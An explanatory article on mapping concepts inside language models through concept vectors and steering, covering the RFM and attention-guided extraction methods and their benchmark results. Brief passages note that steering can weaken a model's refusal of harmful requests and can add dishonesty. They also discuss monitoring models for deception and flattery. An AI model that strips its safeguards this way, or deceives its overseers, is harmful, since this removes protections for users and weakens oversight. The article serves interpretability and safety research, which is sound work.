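# Mapping millions of concepts inside large AI models, and what limits it

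## What a map of concepts inside a model would be

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Training sets the billions of numbers inside it, and no engineer decides what any one of them stands for. Interpretability is the field that studies what such networks have learned and how they use it. One goal of the field is to make a map of concepts, which would record the concepts a model represents internally (such as a mood, a city, a profession or the idea of a lie), where in the network each one appears, and how they relate to one another.

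In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) describe a way to find a named concept inside a model and then push the model's answers towards it, which researchers call steering. They tested it on 512 concepts in openly available models of up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). On a model with 8 billion parameters, they steered about 95% of the concepts successfully, while earlier methods had managed fewer than half. They end the paper by proposing the approach for "mapping the mind" of industry-scale systems and for understanding "the relationships among millions of concepts" stored there, though even one million concepts would be about two thousand times as many as they tested.

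Both the phrase and the number had already appeared in May 2024, when the AI company Anthropic published *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. In it, Anthropic announced that it had identified how Claude 3.0 Sonnet, a model then in public use, represents millions of concepts. Its researchers had looked only at the middle of the network and called the result a rough map. They said they had found a small subset of the concepts the model had learned, and that finding all of them with the same technique would take far more computation than training the model had. The newer work adds a more reliable way to handle one named concept at a time.

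### Tokens, blocks and activations

These models are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects both the token and its position. The lists then pass through a stack of processing stages called blocks. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has 32 blocks. The list a block outputs for a token is called that token's activation at that block, and in a large model it contains thousands of numbers. For a text of T tokens, the activations at each block form a table H with T rows, one per token. After the final block, the model converts the last row into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token.

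Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's list separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps (leaving out some rescaling) as

h′ = h + attention(h)

h_new = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

Both parts add their output to the existing list instead of replacing it. A token's activation after block 20 is therefore its starting list plus the outputs of all twenty blocks.

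To compute attention, a model scores each pair of tokens, and a function called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the third token's scores for the first, the second and itself are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises the constant e to each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights form the third row of the attention matrix, a table with one row and one column per token. In each row, the weight on any later token is zero. A block runs several of these calculations side by side, in attention heads that each have their own matrix. Because each row sums to 1, its entries can be read as shares of a token's attention. Davarmanesh and colleagues use the share that falls on particular words to find where a concept is active.

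### Adding a vector to an activation

Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and several thousand numbers fix a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A concept vector is a direction in that space which researchers take to stand for one concept at one block. To steer with it, they add a multiple of it to every token's activation while the model writes:

H̃ₜ = Hₜ + εv

Here Hₜ is the activation of token t at the chosen block, v is the concept vector for that block, and ε is the steering coefficient, which sets how strongly the vector is applied. Davarmanesh and colleagues give its typical range as −1 to 1. A positive coefficient pushes the answer towards the concept, and a negative one pushes it away.

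Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that v = (0.6, 0.8) stood for sadness and w = (0.8, −0.6) for Boston. Both vectors have length 1, and they are at right angles to each other. To measure sadness in the activation (3, 1), we multiply it by v entry by entry and add the results, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The same calculation with w gives 1.8 for Boston. Steering along v with ε = 0.5 moves the activation to (3.3, 1.4), which raises sadness to 3.1 and leaves Boston at 1.8. Steering with ε = −0.5 instead moves it to (2.7, 0.6), which lowers sadness to 2.1 and also leaves Boston at 1.8.

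A push along one concept's direction leaves another concept unchanged only if the two directions are perpendicular. A space with several thousand dimensions has room for only several thousand perpendicular directions. If a model held millions of concepts as directions in such a space, the directions would have to overlap slightly, and a push along one would also nudge others. Interpretability researchers call this superposition, which Barez and colleagues class as a hypothesis about language models, not an established fact.

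The arithmetic is also exact only at the block where the vector is added. The feed-forward parts of later blocks and the rescaling between them do not respond in proportion to their input, and attention brings in information from other tokens. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that a vector added at block 10 may therefore not reach block 30 intact, although people often infer that it must because blocks add their outputs together. Steering often works anyway, and the note recommends judging it by its measured results rather than justifying it by the transformer's additive design.

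### The linear representation hypothesis

Anyone who looks for concept vectors assumes that concepts correspond to directions, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah divides the hypothesis into two properties. The first, "intensity as scaling", means that more of a concept is represented by a longer vector in the same direction, so 2.6v is twice as much sadness as 1.3v. The second, "composition as addition", means that when several concepts are present together, the activation is the sum of their vectors, as (3, 1) is the sum of 2.6v and 1.8w in the example above. Olah separates these properties from the further claim that every concept takes up a single direction. He thinks the field could adapt fairly easily if that claim turned out to be false, but would be "back to the drawing board" if scaling or addition failed.

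The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that directions are the best description of every concept in a model, and the weak version holds that they describe some concepts. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, are more wary of the weak version because almost no result could refute it. They counted 5 papers that used the term up to 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025, and a large share of the papers they classified assume the hypothesis to justify a tool. In their view, a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the set of test texts. For a map with millions of entries,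 this means that evidence that fear of marriage has a direction in one Llama model is not evidence that the next concept on the list has one, and both concepts would need to be tested again in a new model.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two properties that the word "linear" can refer to. Linear representation, which steering relies on, means that the model stores a concept along a direction. Linear accessibility means that a simple weighted sum of the activation can recover how strongly the concept is present, which is needed to read the concept off while the model runs. The two properties were equivalent in the two-dimensional example because the directions did not overlap, but in a crowded space one can hold without the other.

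### Inventory, locations, relationships

The word "map" covers at least three products, and a method can supply one of them without the others.

An inventory lists the concepts the model represents, so its size depends on what counts as a concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. Most research, and the proposal of Davarmanesh and colleagues, concerns concepts that people can name, so even a complete inventory of those could miss things the model relies on. There are also many nameable concepts. After Anthropic extracted 13 million entries from Claude 3.0 Sonnet, Olah noted that they included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He guessed that at least a hundred times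 as many entries remained to be found.

A concept's locations are the blocks, and the tokens within a text, where it is active. Anthropic's list covered only the middle of the network. Davarmanesh and colleagues scored every block for each of their 512 concepts, so one could fairly call their results a chart of those concepts' locations.

The closing sentence of the 2026 paper promises relationships between concepts, which could mean two things. Two concepts may be related because their vectors lie close together, as Anthropic found with the entries for Alcatraz Island and the 1906 earthquake, which are near its entry for the Golden Gate Bridge. They may also be related because the model uses one to arrive at the other, but closeness does not show whether it does. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2024, when it noted that it still had to find the circuits, the chains of components through which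 such entries affect one another and the output. The 2026 paper's main results contain little about either kind of relationship. The closest is an observation that fears, moods and attachments to places have similar profiles across the blocks, whereas personas and fields of expertise vary more.

### Naming a concept first or labelling it afterwards

Researchers can obtain an entry for the map in two ways. One is to name a concept and search for it. They write one set of prompts that begin with an instruction to evoke the concept, such as to speak as someone afraid of marriage, and another set without that instruction. They record the model's activations for both sets, then use a learning algorithm to find the direction that separates them. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) used this method for the 512 concepts, with an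 algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine.

The alternative is to find the concepts first and name them afterwards. Researchers collect activations from many texts and train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, which the network learns during training. They then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic found its millions of concepts this way.

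Radhakrishnan compares the second approach to fishing with a big net and then sorting through the catch for one species. "Instead, we're going in with bait for the right species of fish," he says in MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. He isn't neutral, since he helped invent the targeted method, but the comparison is fair for someone who already knows which concept to look for. A map with 13 million entries can still miss a particular concept. Olah said his team was a long way from finding an entry for Olah himself, even though Claude had information about him.

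Searching for named concepts has a disadvantage for mapping, because it finds only what someone thought to look for. A map of a million concepts made this way needs a million names before the search can start. Barez and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they compare models designed around a fixed set of concepts with models whose concepts researchers discover later. They think discovery may serve safety better, since the failures that most worry safety researchers are often ones nobody has foreseen. Davarmanesh and colleagues in effect propose matching the scale of discovery methods by searching for named concepts, but they did not have to work out where the list of names would come from for their experiments.

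### Uses in auditing, monitoring and control

People who want such a map mostly want it for safety. Testing a model from outside can show that it has a dangerous ability, but, as Barez and colleagues observe, no number of such tests can show that it lacks one. A good map would help with that. Anthropic suggested in 2024 that the map's entries could serve as a test set for problems that remain after ordinary training has removed every visible symptom. But an entry is weak evidence of how a model will behave. Anthropic found one for sycophantic praise and pointed out that its presence meant only that Claude could flatter people, not that it would.

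Monitoring means watching chosen concepts, such as deception, while the model runs. It doesn't require a full inventory of concepts, but the people doing it must know which block to look at, and the concept must be readable there. Detectors can also raise false alarms. After an alarm, Barez and colleagues would intervene on the model before concluding that it had reasoned deceptively.

Control is the use that has produced the most results so far. According to MIT News, the team behind the 512 concepts could strengthen or weaken traits in a model's answers, and the article gives brevity and reasoning as examples of traits one might strengthen. That team and Anthropic both showed that the same operation can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. This requires access to the model's internals, which anyone who downloads an open model has but customers of a production model normally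 do not. A vector that gives good control in one model may fail in another, and Barez and colleagues add that even a correctly identified internal mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour it helps to produce.

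## Extracting a vector for a named concept

The targeted search compares a model's activations on prompts that evoke a concept with its activations on prompts that do not. Davarmanesh and colleagues took their basic procedure and the list of 512 concepts from *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science* in February 2026.

### Two sets of prompts

Davarmanesh and colleagues start with 400 short statements, such as "Truth is objective" and "Money can't buy happiness", and prompt the model for its thoughts on each one. Half of the prompts begin with a prefix, for example "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and the other half have none. No statement appears in both halves.

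MIT News describes the procedure with 100 prompts that evoke a concept and 100 that do not. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the *Science* paper, reports that as few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough.

The researchers run each prompt through the model and record the activations at every block, which doesn't require generating an answer. Because the prompts differ in length and wording, they take the activation at a token that all prompts share. In chat models, the surrounding software inserts a few such tokens as formatting markers between the user's message and the reply. These markers come after the prefix, so attention can bring information about the prefix into their activations. Earlier work generally chose one marker by hand and used it at every block.

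For each block, this produces a table with 400 rows, one per prompt, and several thousand columns. Each row is labeled 1 if the prompt had the prefix and 0 if it did not. Because there are so many more columns than rows, some weighted sum of the columns can almost always reproduce the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect separation of the training prompts is therefore no evidence that the model represents the concept. Many directions separate the prompts equally well, and the algorithms differ in which one they pick.

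### Means, principal components and regressions

Suppose again that each activation has only two numbers. Two prompts with the prefix give the activations (3, 4) and (3, 0), and two without it give (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first number is 3 with the prefix and 1 without it. The second varies within both groups, perhaps because it reflects how cheerful the statement is.

**Difference in means** subtracts the average activation without the prefix from the average with it:

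v = (mean with prefix − mean without prefix), rescaled to length 1

The two means are (3, 2) and (1, 0), and their difference is (2, 2), which gives v = (0.71, 0.71). The vector points as much along cheerfulness as along the concept, because one of the statements in the prefixed group happened to be very cheerful. Larger groups reduce such accidents, but they don't remove differences that run through the whole data set. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to clean the activations first by passing each one through a sparse autoencoder, amplifying the few dictionary entries that best distinguished the two groups, and rebuilding the activation from the result. Across six difficult concepts, this raised steering success by 4 to 16%, both for difference in means and for vectors taken from linear classifiers.

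**Principal component analysis** (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations spread out most, and it does not use the labels. With h̄ as the average of all n activations, it computes the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ

and takes the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. For the four points, the result is (0.33, 0.94), which is mostly cheerfulness, since cheerfulness varies more than the concept does. Researchers can reduce this problem by applying PCA to the differences between matched prompts, where the statement is the same and only the concept changes. That requires pairs, whereas the other methods here need only a label for each prompt.

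**Linear regression** looks for weights w and a constant b that predict the labels y from the activations. It minimises

Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The last term penalises large weights, so when many sets of weights fit equally well, the fit uses the smallest. The concept vector v is w rescaled to length 1. With a negligible penalty, the four points give w = (0.5, 0) and b = −0.5, which predict every label exactly. Rescaling w gives v = (1, 0).

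**Logistic regression** predicts the probability that a prompt had the prefix:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·hᵢ + b))

Logistic regression chooses the weights that minimise −Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], a penalty that grows as the probability it gives to the correct label falls. Its vector also approaches (1, 0) on these points.

The regressions look better here only because we assumed the second number was irrelevant. If fear of marriage changed both numbers, the regressions would have dropped part of the concept, since the first number alone is enough to predict the labels. We can't tell from the four points which is true. A good predictor only needs to find enough of a difference to tell the groups apart, while a good steering vector has to produce the right change in what the model writes.

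### Recursive Feature Machines

The *Science* paper's preferred algorithm, the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), can model a curved relationship between activations and labels. It fits a predictor, measures which changes in the activation most affect the prediction, then refits with those directions weighted more heavily.

The predictor comes from kernel ridge regression, which compares a new activation with each training activation and adds up the similarities, each with its own weight. Beaglehole and colleagues measure similarity with the Laplace kernel:

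K_M(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

The matrix M sets how much distance in each direction counts, and L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. At first M is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally. The prediction for an activation z is then

f(z) = Σ αᵢ K_M(z, xᵢ), with α = K⁻¹y

where K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training activations. In practice, a small constant added to the diagonal of K keeps the calculation stable, and this is the "ridge" in the name.

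The second step uses the gradient of f, written ∇f. The gradient lists how much the prediction would change if each number in the activation rose slightly, so it points in the direction of steepest increase. RFM computes the gradient at every training activation, multiplies each gradient by itself to form a square matrix, and averages the results:

M_new = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

This matrix is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). It replaces M in the kernel, and the two steps repeat for a fixed number of rounds. The top eigenvector of the final AGOP is the concept vector.

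On the same four points, with L = 4 and no ridge constant, the first fit gives weights α of 0.97 and 1.47 for the prefixed activations and −0.90 and −0.55 for the others. The kernel has a sharp peak at each training point, so the gradient there leaves out that point's own term. In the order the points were listed above, the gradients are (0.06, −0.03), (0.19, 0.07), (0.24, 0.07) and (0.21, 0.02). All four point mainly along the first number, because the predicted label changes mainly with that number. The top eigenvector of their AGOP is about (0.98, 0.22), much closer to the concept than the difference-in-means vector. In the next round, a step along this direction counts nearly seven times as much as an equal perpendicular step.

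Linear regression found (1, 0) with less work, so there is no reason to prefer RFM for these points. RFM has an advantage when no straight boundary separates the groups. Suppose the first number were −3 or 3 equally often with the prefix and 0 without it, and the second number were always 0. Both groups would have the same mean, so difference in means would produce no direction, and linear regression would give the first number a weight of zero. RFM could still find the direction (1, 0), because although the gradients on the two sides point in opposite directions, multiplying each gradient by itself removes the minus signs, so their contributions to the AGOP add up.

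This flexibility is more clearly useful for detection than for steering. A detector can use the curved predictor itself, and also several eigenvectors when a concept takes up more than one direction. Steering adds a straight vector whichever algorithm produced it. Since v and −v are equally valid eigenvectors, researchers also have to use the labels to decide which one points toward more of the concept.

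The evidence does not favour one algorithm in all cases. Davarmanesh and colleagues credit the *Science* paper with showing that supervised methods such as RFM extract better vectors than unsupervised ones such as PCA. They also class difference in means as unsupervised, although it needs labels to determine which activations belong to which average. *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that uses a language model to generate training and test texts from written descriptions of concepts. In its tests, difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but for steering, asking for the concept in the prompt beat every other method. Someone extracting a million vectors would have good reason to try the methods that need the least compute first.

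### Steering 512 concepts

The *Science* paper's benchmark has five classes of roughly 100 concepts each. Davarmanesh and colleagues later reran the paper's method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using RFM and the formatting marker that the original team used at every block. The table gives the share of concepts they steered successfully, according to the benchmark's scoring of the answers, with example concepts from MIT News.

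| Class | Examples | Steered successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Fears | marriage, insects, buttons | 10.3% |
| Love of a place | Boston, Kuala Lumpur | 20.0% |
| Experts | social influencer, medievalist | 54.7% |
| Personas | Ada Lovelace, Neil deGrasse Tyson | 62.5% |
| Moods | boastful, detachedly amused | 99.0% |
| Average of the classes | | 49.3% |

Success rates varied widely around the average. The same algorithm, with the same kind of prompts, succeeded with nearly every mood and failed with about nine in ten fears. Davarmanesh and colleagues later steered nearly all the concepts in the same model after changing how they extracted and applied the vectors, so a failed entry on a map may reflect poor extraction rather than show that the model doesn't represent the concept as a direction.

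The original team worked with several openly available models, including Llama and DeepSeek models, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026). They could not test closed commercial models such as Claude. Their paper reports that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", which is encouraging for mapping the largest systems. But newer models often differ from older ones in training as well as size, so the trend does not show how much size alone matters. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model add another complication, because if a fixed recipe suits some models better than others, differences in steering success can come partly from the recipe.

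Outside the benchmark, the team strengthened the "conspiracy theorist" concept in a large model that accepts both images and text, then asked it about the Blue Marble photograph of Earth taken from Apollo 17. The model answered in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. Steering also improved a model's translation of code from Python to C++, which suggests that a concept vector can affect how well a model does a task as well as its tone.

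*Aggregate and conquer* had already described steering towards particular human and programming languages, poetic English, and one meaning of an ambiguous word. For product reviews, the researchers could train on numerical ratings instead of yes-or-no labels, then steer towards a more or less favourable review. They could also add several concept vectors to combine, for example, dishonesty with Shakespearean English.

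UC San Diego reports that the method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English. This result would be most useful for a map if a vector extracted from prompts in one language also steered answers in another. One entry could then serve every language in which it had passed a test. If researchers instead had to extract a new vector for each language, the work would grow with the number of languages, and they would need further evidence that the vectors represent the same concept.

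### Detecting hallucinated and toxic text

A concept vector can also help detect a concept in text the model reads. Beaglehole and colleagues first train a predictor on the last token's activation at each block. They extract one or more concept vectors from each predictor and score the activation along each vector, as in the sadness example earlier. They then train a final predictor on the scores from all blocks together, so that the detector can combine weak evidence from several blocks instead of relying on one.

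The first version of the paper compared these detectors with judge models, language models asked directly whether a text contains the problem. Its hallucination tests used supplied texts with known labels, so they measured whether a detector could recognise false content, not whether it could detect the model making something up. The table shows accuracy on four tests with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. "Without RFM" means the best result from detectors that used only other methods, chiefly linear and logistic regression.

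| Test | Best with RFM | Best without RFM | Llama asked directly | GPT-4o asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 93.8% | 93.5% | 60.0% | 65.2% |
| HaluEval, general | 84.6% | 84.0% | 76.8% | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 68.4% | 66.1% | 54.3% | 66.9% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2% | 68.6% | 39.9% | 46.2% |

HaluEval-Wild differs from the other tasks because the detector has to sort users' questions into six types that tend to provoke hallucinations. For the general version of HaluEval, the researchers reused directions they had learned from question-answering examples.

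RFM contributed to the best detector on all four tests, but its lead over the other methods was small, and on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild it was well within the reported uncertainty of roughly four to six percentage points. Reading activations mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. On HaluEval, a detector trained on Llama's activations was right almost 94% of the time, compared with 60% for Llama's own answers. Beaglehole and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that models contain more knowledge than their outputs show.

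Part of the gap exists because the detectors trained on labelled examples from the benchmark, while the judge models received only a question. A detector can learn how false answers in one data set tend to look, which may not help with other data sets. When the researchers applied their directions from question answering to general text, the lead over Llama's own judgement fell from 34 percentage points to 8. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, is also a dated standard for judge models.

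A detector can have high accuracy even if it rarely flags anything, so the paper also reports the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses hallucinations or flags text that has none. RFM's advantage over logistic regression was clearer on this measure. With only the best single block, logistic regression reached 71.0% accuracy on the general HaluEval test but an F1 score of 0.244, compared with 0.669 for RFM. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.617, however, so much of that advantage did not require a curved predictor. On FAVA, Llama had an F1 score of zero when asked directly, meaning it correctly flagged no hallucinations.

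Results were similar for toxic, harmful and dishonest content. The best detectors again used RFM, combined several blocks, or did both, and they generally beat GPT-4o. The exception was TruthGen, a test of truthfulness. Detectors built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 beat GPT-4o on it, but those built on the 8-billion-parameter model did not.

### What someone has to supply

Each of the 512 concepts needed a prefix that would evoke it in almost any conversation. Such prefixes work well for personas and moods, because a model can comment on any statement while sounding boastful or imitating Ada Lovelace. It is harder to think of a prefix that would evoke a particular street intersection, a grammatical rule or an intermediate step in a calculation without changing the subject of the prompt.

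The benchmark's five classes mostly contain concepts that can affect a whole answer. Even the place concepts are preferences, such as a person who loves Boston rather than Boston itself. Beaglehole and colleagues also steered other concepts, such as programming languages, so the approach is not restricted to characters and moods. But the success rates across hundreds of concepts come from the five classes, so they are weak evidence about mathematical objects, historical events or parts of a computer program.

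A prefix can also evoke more than its author intended. The one for fear of marriage tells the model to play a character, but the comparison prompts don't, so the resulting vector may include some general tendency to role-play. Comparison prompts that asked the model to play someone with a different fear would help separate the fear of marriage from the role-play, but they would also remove anything the two fears have in common. The prompt writer therefore has to decide which differences belong to the concept.

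Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to". This may be true of the answers steering produces, since a vector can apply a concept more strongly than an instruction does. But the 512 vectors came from prompts. If no wording evokes a concept in the model, the two sets of activations will not differ in the relevant way. The algorithm will still return a vector labeled with that concept, because it always finds some direction that distinguishes the sets.

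## Using attention to find where a concept is active

When Davarmanesh and colleagues reran the *Science* paper's method, it failed for about nine in ten fears, mostly because of the choice of formatting marker. The 2026 paper replaces that choice, and two others that researchers usually make by hand, with measurements of attention to the prefix, meaning the share of a token's attention that falls on the words inserted to evoke a concept. If a marker attends strongly to "someone who is afraid of marriage", its activation probably contains information about that fear, so it is a good place to look for the concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues call this a heuristic and support it with steering results.

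### Choosing a token at each block

Llama's chat format has four of these formatting markers: one that opens a header, the word "assistant", one that closes the header, and a line break. The *Science* team used the marker that closes the header. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried each of the four, with the same prompts and the same algorithm (RFM). The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and its last row shows the attention-based choice. The paper describes the percentages as the share of concepts steered, but they average five test questions per concept, so they are really the share of questions passed.

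| Token | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

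Switching from the closing marker to the opening one raised success with fears from about 10% to about 75%, but lowered success with moods from 99% to about 73%. Researchers could also use different markers at different blocks, but four markers and 32 blocks give 4³² combinations, or about 18 billion billion, which is far too many to test.

Davarmanesh and colleagues instead pick a token t_ℓ at each block ℓ with the rule

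t_ℓ = argmax over t of [ max over p of Σⱼ Aₜⱼ(p) ]

Here A is the attention matrix at that block, t runs over the four markers, p over the prompts with the prefix, and j over the tokens of the prefix. The sum is the share of marker t's attention that falls on the prefix in prompt p. The rule picks the marker with the highest share on any single prompt.

For example, the opening marker might give the prefix 30% of its attention on one prompt and 5% on another, while the closing marker gives it 20% on both. The rule picks the opening marker because 30% is the highest value. Averaging over the prompts would favour the closing marker, by 20% to 17.5%. When the team tried averaging, overall success fell from 78.2% to 73.1%. Success with places fell to 52.7%, though success with personas rose to 68.3%. The result therefore depends a good deal on the method used to summarise attention across prompts,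 and the paper does not explain why the maximum works better overall.

The attention-based choice beat the original closing marker by 29 percentage points and the best fixed marker by 17. Part of this advantage comes from letting the marker vary between classes. Testing all four markers and keeping the best one for each class would average 73.5%, a figure calculated from the paper's table but not reported in it. Nearly all of the remaining advantage comes from the experts. But finding the best marker for each class requires generating and grading answers for all four markers, whereas the attention rule needs only the training prompts.

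The choice of token also mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With the closing marker, difference in means averaged 42.1% and RFM 49.3%. With attention-guided tokens, difference in means, which simply subtracts one average from another, reached 74.4%, PCA 73.8% and logistic regression 69.7%, but linear regression only 50.8%. For a map with a million entries, this is a reason to improve the choice of token before trying a more elaborate algorithm.

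The team also tried picking the marker whose activation differed most between prompts with and without the prefix, but this helped less. They suggest that a prefix also changes activations in ways unrelated to the concept, for instance by shifting the position of every later token.

### Labels that measure attention

A prefix does not affect every prompt equally. One about fear of snakes should change the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but may do little to the answer to "What color is the sky?" Ordinary extraction labels both prompts 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead use the selected token's attention to the prefix as the label:

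y(p) = Σⱼ A(t_ℓ, j)(p) if prompt p has the prefix

y(p) = 0 if it does not

They call these values "soft labels" and compute them separately at each block. If the rule had picked the opening marker in the example above, the two prompts would have labels of 0.30 and 0.05.

The four activations from the earlier example show how soft labels can change a vector. With yes-or-no labels, linear regression found the direction (1, 0), because the first number alone separates the prefixed activations (3, 4) and (3, 0) from the others, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Suppose the prompt at (3, 4) has an attention label of 0.5 and the one at (3, 0) a label of 0.1. The best fit is then w = (0.07, 0.08), which gives v = (0.66, 0.75). The second number now contributes because it was high on the prompt where the token attended more to the prefix. Soft labels help only as far as attention follows the concept, so the new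 vector is better if the second number is part of the fear of marriage and worse if it only reflects how cheerful the statement is.

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they helped a great deal:

| Class | RFM, yes-or-no | RFM, attention | Linear regression, yes-or-no | Linear regression, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 72.7% | 91.5% | 34.1% | 76.2% |
| Love of a place | 77.9% | 95.6% | 31.0% | 84.2% |
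| Personas | 62.7% | 93.6% | 39.6% | 80.0% |
| Experts | 78.6% | 96.5% | 52.7% | 81.2% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 96.9% | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Average | 78.2% | 94.8% | 50.8% | 83.5% |

Together, the new tokens and labels raised RFM's average from 49.3% to 94.8%. Linear regression gained about twice as much from the attention labels as RFM did, enough to outperform RFM with yes-or-no labels. When the team steered the model towards love of Anchorage and asked where it had last felt at peace, it answered about Big Sur, in California, with the vector from yes-or-no labels, and about Anchorage with the vector from attention labels.

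The main comparison gave attention labels a slight advantage. The benchmark keeps the best answer over several steering coefficients, and the team tried ten with attention labels but only six with yes-or-no labels. When they repeated the comparison with the same range for both, attention labels still led by about 95% to 78%. In the repeat, the yes-or-no score for places fell from 78% to 73%, even though extra coefficients cannot lower a best-of-several score if everything else stays the same. Differences of about five points in one class may therefore reflect only variation in the generated answers or their grading.

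### Less even results at 70 billion parameters

The same change of labels had opposite effects on two Llama models of the same size. The table gives average success with RFM, first with the original 400 prompts and then with 1,200.

| Model | Labels | 400 prompts | 1,200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes-or-no | 83.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attention | 72.5% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes-or-no | 74.7% | 72.1% |
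| Llama 3.3 70B | Attention | 83.0% | 85.9% |

With the original prompts, attention labels lowered success on Llama 3.1 in all five classes, even though the team tried more coefficients with them. They raised success on Llama 3.3, the model in the paper's main comparison, but the team again tried more coefficients with them, and stronger ones, which may explain part of the gain. The team ran the check with matching coefficient ranges only on the 8-billion-parameter model.

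With three times as many prompts, attention labels did better than yes-or-no labels on both models, but by less than one point on Llama 3.1. On that model, yes-or-no labels did better for personas (93.2% to 82.5%) and moods (96.9% to 92.4%). Davarmanesh and colleagues write that extra data hurts yes-or-no labels and helps soft ones, which fits their view that yes-or-no labels ignore how unevenly a prefix acts. But on Llama 3.1, yes-or-no labels did slightly better with more data. In the larger runs, the researchers also rescaled every activation to the same length and stretched the attention labels to fill the range from 0 to 1. They did no run that separates the effect of this rescaling from that of the extra prompts.

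The best averages at 70 billion parameters, 84.3% and 85.9%, are well below the 94.8% on the smaller model. The coefficients and other settings also differed, so this doesn't prove that concepts are harder to steer in larger models. But the 94.8% can't be used to estimate how well the method would work on a much larger model.

The team also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and reports that soft labels helped there too. In two of the paper's sample answers, however, the 14-billion-parameter model named Hangzhou as its favourite place after the researchers had used soft labels to steer it towards love of Bogotá or Cairo.

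### Ranking blocks by enrichment

The remaining choice is which blocks to steer. Davarmanesh and colleagues rank them with a permutation test, which compares the observed attention with what random rearrangement would produce. For each prefixed prompt and each attention head, they add up the selected token's attention to the prefix and call the total S_obs. They then shuffle that token's attention weights among the earlier tokens 500 times, and record the new total on the prefix each time:

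p̂ = (number of shuffles with a total ≥ S_obs) / 500

The shuffle leaves out the token's attention to itself and to the first token of the text, which models attend to heavily regardless of its content. A head counts as significant for that prompt if at most about five of the 500 shuffles match the real total, a threshold of 0.01.

A block's concept enrichment score is the fraction of head-prompt pairs that give a significant result. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per block, so 200 prefixed prompts give 6,400 pairs at each block. If 1,600 of them gave significant results, the score would be 0.25.

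To test the ranking, the team took 25 concepts, five from each class, and steered either the k highest-scoring blocks or the k lowest-scoring ones, for every possible k. The highest-scoring blocks worked much better. On the 8-billion-parameter model, however, steering all blocks worked best. On Llama 3.3 70B, steering about 70 of the 80 blocks worked best, and steering about half worked nearly as well. The team didn't use the ranking for the 94.8% result, where they steered every block except the first. The ranking might still save work in a large model. But the lowest-scoring blocks are an easy baseline to beat, and the middle blocks, which researchers already favoured for small models, would have been a harder test.

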